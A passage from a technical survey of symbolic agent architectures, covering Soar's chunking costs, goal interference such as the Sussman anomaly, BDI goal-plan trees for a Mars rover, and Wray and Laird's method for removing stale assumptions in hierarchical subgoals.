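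Going back is harder without a stack. An agent with a stack only has to remove the newest goal when it reaches a dead end. Howes's agent has to know which operator will undo its last action, and it has to learn, for every state, which operator leads back to the state it first came from. The depth-first search in the example needed five rules for making decisions and five for controlling what to learn, considerably more knowledge than a stack-based agent needs for the same search. Howes's method also doesn't suit actions that an agent cannot reverse.

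The agent also cannot work with learning switched off, because it would have no record of where it had been. It must be able to tell one state from another, so it would soon fail in a maze with plain white walls. Searching in imagination is harder still, because the agent must predict the result of each move and then find its way back through states that exist only in its working memory. Howes suggested that in a game such as chess, it might have to return to the actual position and start again each time.

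Howes thought some of these difficulties supported the theory, since people rarely search methodically depth-first. But Howes tested the method only with a small program and left the question of whether people use it to experiments. Others proposed keeping the stack but limiting it to two elements.

### When learning made the agent slower

Howes's method depends on adding a rule for every state and operator that the agent tries. Chunking also adds rules as an agent works, and Soar's developers had already found that a few learned rules could slow the agent down more than they sped it up.

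The trouble came from matching, because before each decision Soar must find every way each rule's conditions fit the contents of working memory. Chunking normally reduces the number of steps in a task, but a complicated new rule can make every step take longer. Tambe and colleagues measured both effects on eight tasks by running them before and after learning. The last column of the table gives the overall change in matching speed, and a figure below 1 means learning slowed the agent down.

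| Task | Reduction in number of actions | Increase in time per action | Overall speed after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight puzzle | 6.5 times | 6.7 times | 0.99 |
| Two queens | 5.2 times | 17 times | 0.32 |
| Grid | 13.5 times | 17 times | 0.85 |
| Magic square | 6.6 times | 25 times | 0.25 |
| Syllogisms | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 10.27 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 times | 1.2 times | 5.16 |
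| Water jugs | 9.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.22 |
| Farmer | 11.1 times | 2.2 times | 5.04 |

On the magic square, Soar ran four times slower after learning only five rules. Learning still looked like a success by the usual measure, the number of actions, because Soar needed less than a sixth as many. Problems this severe were rare. People had tried Soar on several dozen tasks, and the researchers could find expensive chunks in only the first four in the table.

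The grid task shows how one rule can become so expensive. The agent has to get from one point to another on a grid in which each point connects to four neighbours. After finding a route of four steps, it learns roughly this: if four connections in a row lead from here to the destination, take the first of them. To match that rule, Soar follows every possible route, in case one of them ends in the right place. It finds 4 partial matches after one connection, 16 after two, 64 after three and 256 after four, which makes 340 in a single step. Before learning, it needed only 4 per step. For a route of *p* steps, the number is

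(4^(p+1) − 4) / 3

so a route of ten steps would produce about 1.4 million partial matches. Most of this work is useless. The 256 routes of four steps lead to only 25 different points, and the agent wants to reach just one of them.

Tambe and colleagues remedied the problem by barring programmers from giving any attribute more than one value at a time. Instead of having four neighbours under "connected to", a point on the grid now had one under "up", one under "right", and so on. The rule that Soar learned from the same route then applied only to destinations reached by going up, right, up and right from the current point. Matching it took 4 partial matches instead of 340.

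This change eliminated the expensive chunks in all four tasks. Learning had slowed the eight puzzle from 28.7 seconds to 34.6, but in the restricted version it cut the time from 26.7 seconds to 8.9.

The restriction also made each rule cover fewer cases. To match the range of the original rules, the restricted agent needed 86 rules instead of 11 in the eight puzzle, and 142 instead of 17 in the grid task. Tambe and colleagues chose extra practice problems by hand to fill the gaps, so the 8.9 seconds leaves out the time the agent took to learn those rules. To address this, they gave both versions 20 random eight-puzzle problems and let them learn as they went. The restricted version was faster on every problem, although it needed more decisions.

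Programmers also had to describe sets differently. If a table held three blocks, they could no longer list all three under one attribute for Soar to match at once. They had to arrange the blocks in a chain, which the agent went through one at a time. The researchers expected converting R1-Soar, which had about 450 rules, to take a week or two, but it took one person two days. R1-Soar was a fairly easy case, because it used only four such sets and had no chunks that were slow to match before the conversion.

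Rules that each take little work to match can also slow the agent down as they accumulate. After the agent had learned 142 of them in the grid task, each action took about twice as long as before learning. Tambe and colleagues hoped that parallel computers would offset this slowdown but described the idea as speculation. They also identified a worst case, a branching network in which every destination has its own separate route. If the agent has to learn all of the routes, the restricted version ends up doing as much matching as the original. Its only advantage is that the work increases gradually instead of all at once with a single rule.

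A simpler remedy would have been to stop matching after a fixed time. Tambe and colleagues rejected this because a time limit could interrupt a slow rule at the wrong moment, causing a disaster if the rule was controlling important equipment. The same objection applies to Soar's depth limit and its cap on elaboration cycles. Soar probably has them anyway because they stop a loop whatever its cause.

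Soar did not adopt the restriction as a general rule. Its current version has a command for declaring that an attribute has several values, which lets the software put a rule's conditions in a more efficient order. Rules that take a lot of computation to match still cause trouble in practice, whether or not they were learned. Marinier lists them among the main reasons Soar agents run slowly, and recommends splitting up such a rule, reordering its conditions or redesigning the agent. Marinier's guide also describes a rare case in which an agent suddenly appeared to stop but was using up memory as fast as it could, and eventually crashed.

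Soar's other limits offer little protection against such a crash. Users can limit how long a decision cycle may take, but Soar checks the time only after the cycle's output phase, which an agent stuck in matching may never reach. Soar also has a warning for excessive memory use, but the developers left it out of the standard version because the check takes too much computation.

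## How did goals get in each other's way?

The safeguards against runaway subgoaling deal with one goal and the subgoals beneath it. But an agent can reach each subgoal promptly and still fail, because the steps that achieve one undo another. This problem, called goal interference, can happen between parts of a single goal or between separate goals that an agent pursues at the same time.

### The Sussman anomaly

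The best-known example has the same three blocks and the same goal as the earlier Soar example, a tower with A on B and B on C, except that C starts on top of A. Gerald Sussman described the problem in 1973 in an account of the planning program HACKER, and researchers now call it the Sussman anomaly.

Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, works through what happens in STRIPS, a planner from 1971 that used means-ends analysis. STRIPS has two actions available. It can clear a block by removing everything on top of it, and it can put one clear block on another. It assumes at first that it can achieve the parts of a goal one after the other, in the order given, so it starts with A on B:

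1. Clear A by taking C off it.
2. Put A on B, which achieves the first part.
3. Clear B by taking A off again, because B has to be clear before it can move.
4. Put B on C, which achieves the second part.
5. Put A on B again.

The opposite order is worse. B and C are both clear, so the planner can put B on C immediately, but C is still on A. To clear A, the planner then has to remove both blocks, which undoes the part it has just achieved. It puts A on B, takes it off again to put B on C, and then puts A back, which makes six actions.

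Three actions are enough: clear A, put B on C, and put A on B. A planner that finishes one part before starting the other can't find this plan, whichever part it starts with. Dyer points out in *CS 540 Lecture Notes* that the plan begins and ends with work towards putting A on B, with work towards putting B on C in between. The planner has to leave the first part unfinished, achieve the second, and then return to the first. Teaching notes from the University of Illinois use the example to warn students that solving a problem's subgoals separately doesn't always work.

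STRIPS did not check whether an action had undone a goal it had already achieved, but HACKER kept a record of achieved goals and checked for actions that would violate them. When clearing block B would have undone the goal of having A on B, HACKER reversed the order of the two goals. When that order also led to a violation, it allowed the violation and ended up with the same result as STRIPS.

Tate's planner INTERPLAN made better use of the second violation. When it detected that clearing A would undo B on C, it moved "A is clear" ahead of "B on C" in its list of things to achieve and planned again from the start. This produced the three-action plan in about two seconds of total computing time.

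INTERPLAN still began by assuming that goals would not interfere. Tate considered this a very powerful rule of thumb, and wanted the planner to drop it only after proving a conflict, because very few of the possible ways to interleave the steps are worth considering. But a condition that INTERPLAN had moved forward might clash with an earlier goal and have to be moved again, and if two conditions clashed in both orders, INTERPLAN could not resolve the conflict.

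Two wasted moves hardly matter with toy blocks, but the same kind of conflict can make a task impossible for a simple planner. For example, a program that has to swap the values in two computer registers might start by copying the first value into the second register. This overwrites the second value, which the program still needs and cannot get back.

Later planners no longer fixed an order in advance. The partial-order planner in Dyer's notes picks an unsolved goal, chooses an action for it, and then removes threats, which are actions that could undo a condition another action relies on. It does this by requiring one action to come before or after another, and leaves the remaining steps unordered.

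A programmer can also keep an agent's goals from interfering with each other by giving it the right knowledge. With C on top of A, the scoring rule from the earlier Soar example gives a score of 1 to only one first move, putting C on the table, and then leads straight to the three-move plan. But the rule works only because somebody had already worked out that towers should be built from the bottom up.

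### Separate goals at the same time

A planner that runs into the Sussman anomaly hasn't moved any blocks yet, so it can throw the plan away. BDI agents have usually already acted by the time their goals conflict. They follow plans that a programmer wrote beforehand, and they take on new goals while still working on old ones. Each intention has its own stack of plans, and the agent may take a step from one stack and then a step from another.

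In *Towards Alternative Approaches to Reasoning About Goals*, Shaw and Bordini give the example of a Mars rover that has to take soil samples at two sites. The rover drives to the first site, but before it takes the sample, it switches to the plan for the second goal and drives to the second site. When it resumes the first plan, the next step is to take a sample, but the rover is now in the wrong place. Each plan would have worked if the rover had followed it alone.

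Most of the software for building autonomous agents did nothing to prevent conflicts between their goals. Winikoff calls it "surprisingly naive" about interactions between goals in *An Integrated Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, since it usually could not detect them. Programmers had to foresee each conflict and write code to avoid it.

Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003), in *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*, proposed a method that lets the agent find the conflicts itself. It relies on a goal-plan tree, which sets out every way the agent could achieve a goal with the plans it has. For one of the rover's samples, the tree looks like this:

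- Goal: carry out a soil experiment at the first site
  - Plan: the soil experiment
    - Subgoal: be at the first site (one plan: drive there)
    - Subgoal: analyse the soil (one plan)
    - Subgoal: transmit the results
      - First plan: transmit from the present position
      - Second plan: move closer to the lander, then transmit

A plan succeeds only if the agent achieves all of its subgoals, whereas a goal needs only one of its plans to succeed.

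The software then works up the tree from the bottom, attaching a summary of effects to each goal and plan. An effect is definite if it will occur whichever plans the agent chooses, and possible if it depends on the choice. Being at the first site is a definite effect of the soil experiment, because every version of the experiment includes driving there. Being near the lander is only a possible effect, because one of the two ways of transmitting the results doesn't require it. The summaries also list the conditions that must be true before a plan starts and that must stay true until it ends.

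With these summaries, the agent can identify where one step depends on another. For example, driving to the first site puts the rover where it has to be for the soil analysis. The agent protects that condition from the rover's arrival until the analysis is finished. If the plan for the second goal is about to drive the rover away during that time, the agent delays that plan. A goal that doesn't involve moving, such as photographing the sky, could go ahead in the meantime. The agent also checks for conflicts before it accepts a new goal.

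### How well the scheduling worked

Thangarajah added this reasoning to JACK, a toolkit for building BDI agents, and compared the new version with the ordinary one. The experiments varied how many goals the agent pursued in parallel and how much those goals interacted. Shaw (2010) reports in *Reasoning about Goal-Plan Trees in Autonomous Agents* that the agents with the extra reasoning achieved more of their goals. The largest increase in computing time in any experiment was half a second. That delay hardly matters for a rover that takes minutes to cross a few metres, but it might be noticeable to a fighter pilot.

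*Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem* (Shaw, Farwer and Bordini, 2008) gives more exact figures for a different version of the method, which represents goals and plans as a Petri net, a diagram in which moving tokens determine which steps can happen next. The paper compares this version with a "dummy" agent that had the same goals and plans but didn't reason about conflicts.

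The researchers simulated interference by having goals store values in shared variables. If another goal overwrote a value before the first goal had read it, the first goal failed. The reasoning agent consistently achieved all its goals in these tests.

Goals can also interfere with each other by using up a limited resource, such as battery charge. In one test, each agent had 30 goals that drew on five types of resource, and the researchers repeated each set-up 50 times. The dummy agent started all 30 goals and used much of its supply on goals that it could not finish. The reasoning agent started only the goals it had enough resources to finish. When supplies were low or moderate, it achieved 36 to 96 per cent more goals than the dummy agent in about the same time.

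In a final test with 20 goals, Shaw and colleagues combined the two kinds of conflict and also let the agent save effort by using one step for several goals, as a rover might by transmitting two sets of results together. These kinds of reasoning did not contradict each other, which had been a worry because the plan that avoided interference might, for example, also have used the most energy. However, the dummy agent now failed to achieve some of its goals even when resources were plentiful.

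The dummy agent is a weak baseline because it starts everything at once and takes no precautions. A competent programmer who knew that two goals clashed would have written a rule to keep them apart. The experiments are therefore good evidence that goals interfere when nobody manages them, but they don't show that automatic summaries work better than careful programming.

It is also uncertain how well the method handles bigger problems. Thangarajah's trees were fairly shallow, and Shaw notes that the amount of summary information can grow exponentially as trees grow. Shaw and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any order of steps achieves all the top-level goals without breaking a condition or running out of resources. No known method does this quickly in every case. Their tests ran quickly, which suggested to them that some types of tree are much easier than the worst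 case.

Some systems avoid most of this computation by having the developer declare which types of goals conflict with each other. In a cleaning robot, the developer might specify that keeping the battery charged inhibits every other goal. The agent then has fewer goals and plans to consider, but it cannot do anything else while it charges, even something harmless. Refusing every goal that might conflict with another would be worse still. Shaw warns that such an agent would adopt very few goals or none, since almost any action could conflict with something.

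Guarding conditions doesn't prevent every conflict, either. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* gives an example in which a rover has to do a soil experiment at one place and recharge its battery at another. It has enough charge to reach either place, but not to go from one to the other without recharging. If it does the experiment first, it achieves that goal without undoing anything, but it can never reach the charger, so it has to recharge first. According to the same paper, researchers now call managing such interactions while the agent runs "intention progression", and some recent methods simulate many possible orders of steps before choosing the next step. Logan, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, in *Progressing Intention Progression*, complained that research on goal-plan trees was fragmented and called for a contest between different methods.

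### Why one stack was not enough

A single goal stack crudely prevents the rover's mistake. The newest goal has sole control, so a second goal cannot drive the rover away in the middle of the first. But a stack is meant for goals that each serve the one above. Taking a sample at one site is not a step towards taking a sample at another, so the second goal has no correct place on the stack.

Some goals also never end. In *General guidance*, Marinier distinguishes achievement goals, which are complete once the agent reaches the desired state, from maintenance goals, such as keeping an aircraft at its present altitude. A maintenance goal stays in control indefinitely if it is the newest on the stack; otherwise, it has to wait while the aircraft drifts.

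In Soar, switching goals has an additional cost. When the agent selects an operator for a more urgent goal in the top state, it loses the old operator's substate and any unfinished work there. (Soar can also remove a substate because a fact that it relied on has changed, with the same loss of data.)

Soar programmers have developed several ways around this. Marinier writes in *Soar Programmer's Guide* that there is usually "no established consensus" on the right way to do something in Soar, and offers advice based on experience. Marinier's *concurrent goals* describes four approaches, but no measurements support the comparison.

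### Floating and joint goals

TacAir-Soar, which simulated fighter pilots, used floating subgoals. A pilot might have to answer the radio during a long flight to a waypoint. When a message arrived, the agent added a subgoal for handling it to the bottom of the goal stack. After dealing with the message, the agent removed this subgoal and continued flying to the waypoint. It lost no work, because the goals above had stayed in place.

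Some Soar developers disliked this because answering the radio is not part of flying to a waypoint. It can also cause practical problems. When Soar learns a rule from handling the message, chunking may include irrelevant facts about the flight in the rule's conditions. The rule may then never match again. If it does match later, it could interrupt the main goal, which the programmer was trying to avoid.

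Marinier does not object to floating subgoals that relate to the goal above them. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) presents a design that builds in this relationship by letting a plan contain its own rules for responding to events. When an event triggers one of these rules, the agent inserts the response ahead of the plan's remaining steps, then carries on. A programmer could therefore put the response to a radio message in the plans where it belongs, so that it would not appear beneath unrelated goals.

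Marinier's second approach is to write one joint goal, such as walking and chewing gum, instead of a separate goal for each activity. The joint goal has its own operators and preferences for switching between the two. This gives the programmer full control over how the steps fit together, and the agent can still just walk if it never needs to chew gum.

However, the programmer has to write a separate joint goal for every combination that might occur. With *n* goals, the number of combinations of two or more is

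2^n − n − 1

so an agent with 4 goals could need 11 joint goals, and an agent with 10 could need 1,013. Most programmers avoid this approach unless they need only one or two joint goals.

### Interrupted goals

The third approach lets an urgent goal interrupt the current one, which the agent resumes afterwards. Marinier's example is an agent that counts to 100. In the top state, a rule proposes the operator "count to 100". No rule can apply it directly, so Soar creates a substate. There, one operator sets the count to 0, another adds 1 each time Soar selects it, and when the count reaches 100, a third reports that counting is complete.

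Suppose a message arrives when the count is at 73. A rule in the top state proposes an operator for responding to the message and gives it a "best" preference. Soar selects that operator, which removes the counting substate and the 73 stored there. After the agent responds, Soar selects "count to 100" again and creates a new substate with no count in it, so the agent starts again from 0.

If messages arrive regularly and less than 100 counts apart, the agent never finishes. It can take a very long time even if they arrive at random. Suppose that counting takes 100 decisions, that the chance of a message at each decision is *p*, and that handling a message takes one decision. If the agent has to start over each time, the average number of decisions it needs is

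(1/(1 − p)^100 − 1) / p

If it could continue from where it stopped, the average would be only 100/(1 − p).

| Chance of a message at each decision | Average decisions if the agent starts over | Average decisions if it resumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 327 | 102 |
| 1 in 20 | 3,358 | 105 |
| 1 in 10 | about 376,000 | 111 |

Starting over is acceptable for a short goal with few interruptions, but it can do damage if the goal affects the outside world. For example, an agent that reports each number to another system as it counts will send 1, 2, 3 and so on again each time it restarts. In *General guidance*, Marinier mentions a similar problem with an agent that requests the next available ID number from an external system, where each restart could use up another number.

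The remedy is to make the goal re-entrant, so that the agent can leave it at any point and resume where it left off. In the example, the agent now stores the count in the top state, and a rule links each new counting substate to it. The operator that sets the count to 0 applies only if there is no count yet. When the agent comes back from its message, it finds the count at 73 and adds 1. After reaching 100, it deletes the count.

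This still works with chunking. But the programmer has to decide what the agent needs to resume, store that in the top state and leave everything else in the substate. Storing too much makes Soar learn unnecessary rules. Storing anything there before the subgoal finishes also goes against Marinier's usual advice to return results only at the end, because code that returns them piece by piece is harder to follow and maintain.

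Sam Wintermute, another Soar programmer, tried to automate the process with general rules that saved the data from every substate in the top state. Marinier says this mostly worked but had two problems. The rules looked up a goal's saved data by the goal's name, and this failed when a more important radio message arrived while the agent was handling another, because both goals had the same name. The agent also had no general way to tell when it was safe to delete the saved data. In both cases, the agent needed knowledge of the particular task.

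### A pool of goals

In Marinier's fourth approach, the agent keeps all its goals, with the data for each, in a pool in the top state instead of on the stack. Programmers at Soar Technology packaged this approach as the New Goal System. A subgoal is a goal with a link to another goal, and the agent usually creates no substates. Rules propose operators for every goal in the pool and typically mark them as indifferent, so the agent switches between goals at random and makes progress on several of them. The counting agent keeps its count with the goal, so answering a message does not affect the count.

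This is the most flexible of the four approaches, but without substates the agent can no longer learn by chunking. The pool also recreates the rover's problem. One goal can change data that another is using, and it takes extra work to write a sequence of steps that nothing should interrupt. Two goals might also query the agent's long-term memory at the same time, which Soar treats as an error. The programmer has to add rules to control access to anything the goals share, as in any software that does several things at once.

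Goals can also interfere when their operators share a name. Large agents often have several goals with an operator called "init", which sets up whatever the goal needs. In an example in *General guidance*, one goal's "init" sets a colour to blue and another's sets it to red. If the rules that carry out these operators check only the operator's name, both rules act whenever the agent selects either operator, and the colour becomes both blue and red. Marinier therefore advises programmers to have each rule check which goal it serves. This bug can occur with substates as well as with a goal pool.

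Some programmers find the New Goal System too complex and write their own. One told Marinier that three rules would be enough, though Marinier suspects it would take closer to eight. Others have suggested combining the two styles, with a pool to preserve each goal's data and substates to do the work. In principle, this would let an agent switch between goals without losing its place and still learn from what it does. As far as Marinier knows, nobody has tried it in a real system.

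## What went wrong when the world changed during a subgoal?

A Soar agent can lose work it still needs when something interrupts it. It can also keep the results of earlier thinking after the situation behind them has changed. The Soar manual gives the example of an exploration robot that decides to travel to a distant place partly because it has plenty of power. If its power reserves then fail, and no rule passes this on to the subgoal in which it made the decision, the robot carries on as if it still had plenty of power. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) examined this problem in detail and tested a change to Soar meant to prevent it.

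### Facts that outlast their reasons

Soar's working memory contains two kinds of facts, inferences and assumptions, which differ in how long they last. An inference lasts only as long as the facts it came from. If a rule concludes that a block is clear because nothing is on top of it, Soar withdraws that conclusion as soon as something is on top of it. An assumption stays in memory until a rule removes it or Soar removes the state that contains it. The facts that an operator adds to its own state are normally assumptions.

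Agents need assumptions for some ordinary tasks. When an agent counts, each new total replaces the one it came from, so it would lose count if Soar withdrew every fact whose basis was gone. Agents also need assumptions to imagine hypothetical situations and to remember things they can no longer perceive. The Theo architecture avoided stale assumptions by not allowing any, and its agents generally couldn't remember earlier input.

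Problems arise when an assumption in a substate depends on facts in the states above. Older versions of Soar recorded which facts had led to an impasse, and removed the substate if those facts changed. But they did not record facts that the agent used later, while working in the substate. The Procedural Reasoning System had a similar weakness. Its programmers listed the conditions that had to hold during each subgoal, and the agent could miss a change in any condition they had left out.

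Wray and Laird illustrate the problem with an example that occurred in an experimental system. An agent has to build a tower with block 1 on block 2 and block 2 on block 3. It has picked up block 2 to get at block 3 and needs somewhere to put block 2 down. It finds a space on the table and stores the assumption that this space is empty. Then something knocks block 3 into the space. The assumption is still in the agent's memory, so the agent tries to put block 2 where block 3 now is.

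Their other example is a simulated pilot in TacAir-Soar who is about to intercept enemy aircraft. If the rules of engagement allow deadly force, the pilot should attack offensively when friendly planes equal or outnumber enemy planes, and defensively otherwise. To choose, the pilot counts the combatant planes on each side. Suppose there are two friendly planes and three enemy planes, so the pilot chooses the defensive attack, and then one enemy flees. The pilot's rules now call for an offensive attack, but the count of three is an assumption that stays in memory, so the pilot continues the defensive attack. Meanwhile, other friendly pilots may be acting on the expectation that this one has switched to the offensive.

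An agent could also act in a lower state before it had finished updating the states above it, as *Ensuring Reasoning Consistency in Hierarchical Architectures* (Wray and Laird, 1998) describes. Soar's top-down order of processing now prevents this, but it doesn't help when an agent makes a correct assumption that later becomes false.

### Rules for removing stale facts

The most direct remedy is for the programmer to write rules that detect and remove stale assumptions. The Entropy Reduction Engine, another agent system of the time, relied on rules about what was physically impossible, such as a robot being in two places at once. For the pilot, a rule could delete the count whenever an enemy plane leaves.

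But the programmer has to foresee everything that might make each assumption false, including events that mainly concern other subgoals. This removes much of the advantage of dividing a task into subgoals, which is being able to work on one without thinking about the rest. TacAir-Soar had more than 450 subtasks, and its goal stack sometimes grew more than ten levels deep. Wray and Laird concluded from experience with it and other complex agents that such rules took a lot of work and still left gaps. The resulting failures were hard to understand and reproduce.

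### A record for every assumption

They therefore wanted the architecture to do the checking. Wray and Laird (1998), in *Maintaining Consistency in Hierarchical Reasoning*, had already proposed two ways of doing this. One, called assumption justification, records which facts in higher states each assumption depends on. If one of those facts disappears, Soar withdraws only the assumptions that depend on it, which makes this the most precise remedy.

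It also needs a lot of computation. Each time the agent adds a fact to a substate, Soar may have to combine the records of all the facts already there. In the worst case, the total work for *n* facts grows in proportion to

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

which is 55 for 10 facts and 5,050 for 100.

Soar also has to keep assumptions that the agent has replaced. Suppose the pilot changes the count from two to three because of a new radar contact. If Soar later withdraws the new count because the contact has gone, it has to restore the old count, so it can't delete it. An assumption may also acquire a second set of reasons, so Soar has to check those reasons too before withdrawing it.

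Members of the Soar group at the University of Michigan built this version and tried it in a flight simulator. The agent took at least twice as long as the original. Some manoeuvres lasted for minutes, and the records accumulated throughout, using more and more memory. The group abandoned the approach, although Wray and Laird acknowledge that further work might have reduced these problems.

### Dropping the whole subgoal

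The other method, Dynamic Hierarchical Justification, keeps one record for the whole substate. Soar's current manual calls this record the goal dependency set. The method works as follows:

1. When an operator creates an assumption in a substate, Soar looks at each fact that the rule tested.
2. If the fact belongs to a higher state, Soar adds it to the substate's dependency set.
3. If the fact is an inference made in the same substate, Soar traces it back to the facts it came from and treats each of them in the same way. It then marks the inference so that it won't trace it again.
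4. If the fact is an assumption in the same substate, Soar skips it, because the set already includes whatever that assumption depends on.
5. If any fact in the set later changes or disappears, Soar removes the substate and every substate below it.

Soar traces each fact at most once, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of facts. It discards all the assumptions together, so it never has to restore an old one. Inferences alone add nothing to the set, because Soar already withdraws them individually.

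In the pilot's case, the count depends on the enemy plane, so the plane is in the dependency set. When the plane flees, Soar removes the subgoal that contains the count. If the pilot still needs a count, it starts over.

This can discard conclusions that are still valid. If the same substate also held a conclusion about the friendly planes, Soar would remove that too, even though the enemy's departure had no bearing on it. The Soar manual admits that removing the whole state may seem like "a severe over-reaction", but argues that it takes less computation than finding the assumption at fault. The method relies on programmers dividing the task so that the facts in a subgoal mostly depend on the same things, because most of them would then have to be removed anyway. Wray and Laird warn that constant restarts could cripple an agent whose task doesn't divide this way.

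Soar removes subgoals automatically, so it reacts immediately but cannot evaluate whether a goal is still worth pursuing. RETSINA, a system for building agents, instead monitored the facts that mattered to a plan. When one changed, the planner could check whether the plan needed repair. This was more flexible, but the planner first had to work out which parts of the plan the change affected.

In older versions of Soar, a driving robot might store a fact based on a red light and continue with the same subgoal after the light turned green. Chunking could then produce a rule that required the light to be red and green at once, which would never match. Soar now removes the substate when the light changes, which has the side benefit of preventing chunking from learning such rules.

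### The cost in a world that stands still

Wray and Laird compared the old and new versions of Soar using agents that other people had written for the old one. They left the original agents unchanged, and for the new version they kept the same division into subtasks and changed rules only where the agent needed it to behave correctly. This made it harder for them to favour their own method by writing a better agent for it.

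In the first test, each agent built the three-block tower on a table nine blocks wide, from 981 different starting positions. The blocks moved only when the agent moved them, so the new method had little to detect, and the test mainly measured the method's overhead.

| Average per task | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 87.1 | 141.1 | +62% |
| Rule firings | 720.3 | 855.6 | +19% |
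| Processor time (milliseconds) | 413.1 | 391.6 | −5% |

The agent made more decisions because it kept losing subtasks and having to select them again. For instance, when it picked up a block to stack it, the situation changed enough for Soar to drop the stacking subtask.

Surprisingly, processor time fell even though the agent was doing more. Wray and Laird attribute this mainly to the new rules' more specific conditions, which made them quicker to match. An informal check of several runs showed 10 to 15 per cent fewer partial matches. This was lucky for these particular rules, and Wray and Laird say that matching could just as well take longer in another task. The safer conclusion is that the extra checking did not slow this agent down.

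They also tried the case that started the discussion, in which block 3 moves while the agent is holding block 2. The old agent failed because its programmer had assumed that blocks stay where they are. Since block 3 was already on the table, the new agent dropped the subtask of putting it there and put block 2 on top of it. When another block appeared in the chosen space instead, the agent dropped only the subtask of putting block 2 down and looked for a different space. No one had written rules for either event. This is only a demonstration, but it is the study's most direct evidence that the method works as designed.

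### Two pilots on patrol

Converting TacAir-Soar would have taken many months, so the second test used a smaller version called Micro-TacAir-Soar. It ran in the same simulator and followed the same tactics, but its pilots could fly only a few missions and had about a tenth as many rules. A lead pilot flew a patrol route and intercepted one enemy plane, while a second pilot, the wing, stayed in formation. Each run lasted ten minutes of simulated time. Recording detailed logs slowed an agent down, so in each of the 99 runs one randomly chosen pilot kept the logs and only the other's performance counted.

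| | Lead, old version | Lead, new version | Wing, old version | Wing, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the agent | 591 | 539 | 591 | 539 |
| Commands to the aircraft | 109 | 143 | 1,704 | 869 |
| Rule firings | 2,438 | 2,064 | 16,540 | 6,321 |
| Processor time (milliseconds) | 1,683 | 1,030 | 12,576 | 2,175 |

Processor time fell by 39 per cent for the lead. Wray and Laird report an 81 per cent improvement for the wing, though their averages give a figure closer to 83 per cent.

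Most of the wing's improvement came from eliminating duplicate commands to the aircraft, not from catching stale assumptions. The old wing stored each command in the subtask that had issued it, where other subtasks could not find it, so two subtasks sometimes sent the same command. The new wing kept its commands in the top state, where every subtask could check them. The new method required this change, but a programmer could presumably have made it in the old version too. The lead's smaller improvement is therefore probably a better guide to what other agents would gain.

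The lead sent more commands than before. During a hard turn, its current heading kept changing, so Soar kept dropping and restarting the subtask that calculated the new heading. Each restart could give a slightly different answer, such as 90.1 degrees instead of 90.2, and the lead would then send another command.

Restarts also delayed the lead's missiles. The average time between an enemy coming within range and the pilot pressing the fire button rose from 0.268 seconds to 0.945. Part of the increase came from dividing the launch into separate subtasks, each needing its own decision, and the rest came from restarts while the pilot was lining up the shot. Wray and Laird say the new pilots were aiming more accurately, but give no figures. They also report that the new pilots let no enemy escape that the old ones would have hit. The extra two-thirds of a second was therefore harmless in this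 scenario, but it might not be against a faster opponent.

### Agents that had depended on the fault

As they had expected, Wray and Laird were able to delete rules used only to catch stale assumptions, 44 in all. But they were surprised to find that some of the old agents had worked only because of the inconsistency.

The most striking case was the missile launch. In the old agent, one subtask covered both pressing the fire button and waiting a few seconds for the missile to clear the aircraft. The subtask could start only if no missile was in the air. Pressing the button made that condition false, but the old version of Soar let the subtask continue, so the agent waited as it should and then guided the missile by keeping the target on radar.

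The new version removed the firing subtask as soon as the missile was in the air. The pilot never waited, so it never registered that it had a missile to guide. It kept selecting the firing subtask until it had fired all its missiles at the enemy plane without success. Wray and Laird fixed this by making the wait a separate subtask that depended on a missile being in the air.

Other rules relied on the inconsistency to trigger them. When a pilot was trying to get closer to another aircraft, the old agent stored various calculations about its course. A clean-up rule deleted these when the subtask was still selected but the reasons for it no longer held. In the new version, Soar removes the subtask as soon as those reasons no longer hold, so the rule never acted. Wray and Laird rewrote the calculations as inferences from the conditions that started the subtask, and Soar then withdrew them without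 a clean-up rule.

In the blocks world, stricter checking exposed a gap the programmer had left in the agent's rules. The rules for starting to stack a block assumed that the gripper was empty. The old version of Soar continued the subtask after the agent picked up a block, so the gap only mattered in problems that began with a block in the gripper, which the old agent could not solve. The new version dropped the subtask while the block was still in the gripper, and the agent needed 16 new rules to continue from there.

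Without these repairs, the saving in rules might have been larger. The blocks agent went from 188 rules to 175, and the pilots from 591 to 539, a reduction of about 9 per cent. Wray and Laird deleted 111 of the pilots' rules, added 59 and altered 65. Many of the deletions and additions just moved a rule from one subtask to another. They found the work easier than one might expect from these numbers, because each unexpected restart showed which rule needed attention. Previously, a programmer might have seen only a pilot behaving oddly, with little sign of the cause.

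### What Soar no longer protects

A Soar agent can no longer use a substate to remember something regardless of what happens above it. If a pilot agent needs to recall an aircraft's altitude at a particular moment, it must store the altitude in the top state, because Soar would remove a substate that relied on the altitude as soon as the aircraft climbed. But Soar keeps no dependency set for the top state, because there is no state above it, so the guarantee doesn't apply there and the programmer must again remove outdated facts. According to the Soar manual, agents in changing environments will often need to keep most of their assumptions in the top state.

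Some sequences shouldn't stop halfway. The programmer can protect one from later changes by copying the facts it needs into the top state and writing rules to delete the copies afterwards. An agent may also have to tidy up after an interruption. Wray and Laird use the example of a cook who has to take an injured child to hospital and should turn off the stove first. Soar will drop the subgoal of cooking, but it will turn off the stove only if the programmer has written a rule to do so. The re-entrant goals that Marinier recommends for interruptions also help when the dependency set removes a substate.

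### How strong the evidence is

Wray and Laird were testing their own method, and Wray had worked on the problem for a doctoral thesis. They also converted the agents themselves, so each time they compared an old agent on the old version with a partly rewritten agent on the new one. They used other people's agents as the benchmark, which reduces these concerns but doesn't remove them.

They tested two tasks, chosen mainly because agents for them already existed. They measured programming effort by the number of rules, although they acknowledge that this is a coarse measure because some rules are much harder to write than others. More importantly, they did not report how often the old agents acted on stale assumptions, or how often the new ones avoided doing so. The experiments are good evidence that the method was practical in these two tasks, but they don't establish how much bad behaviour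 it prevented.

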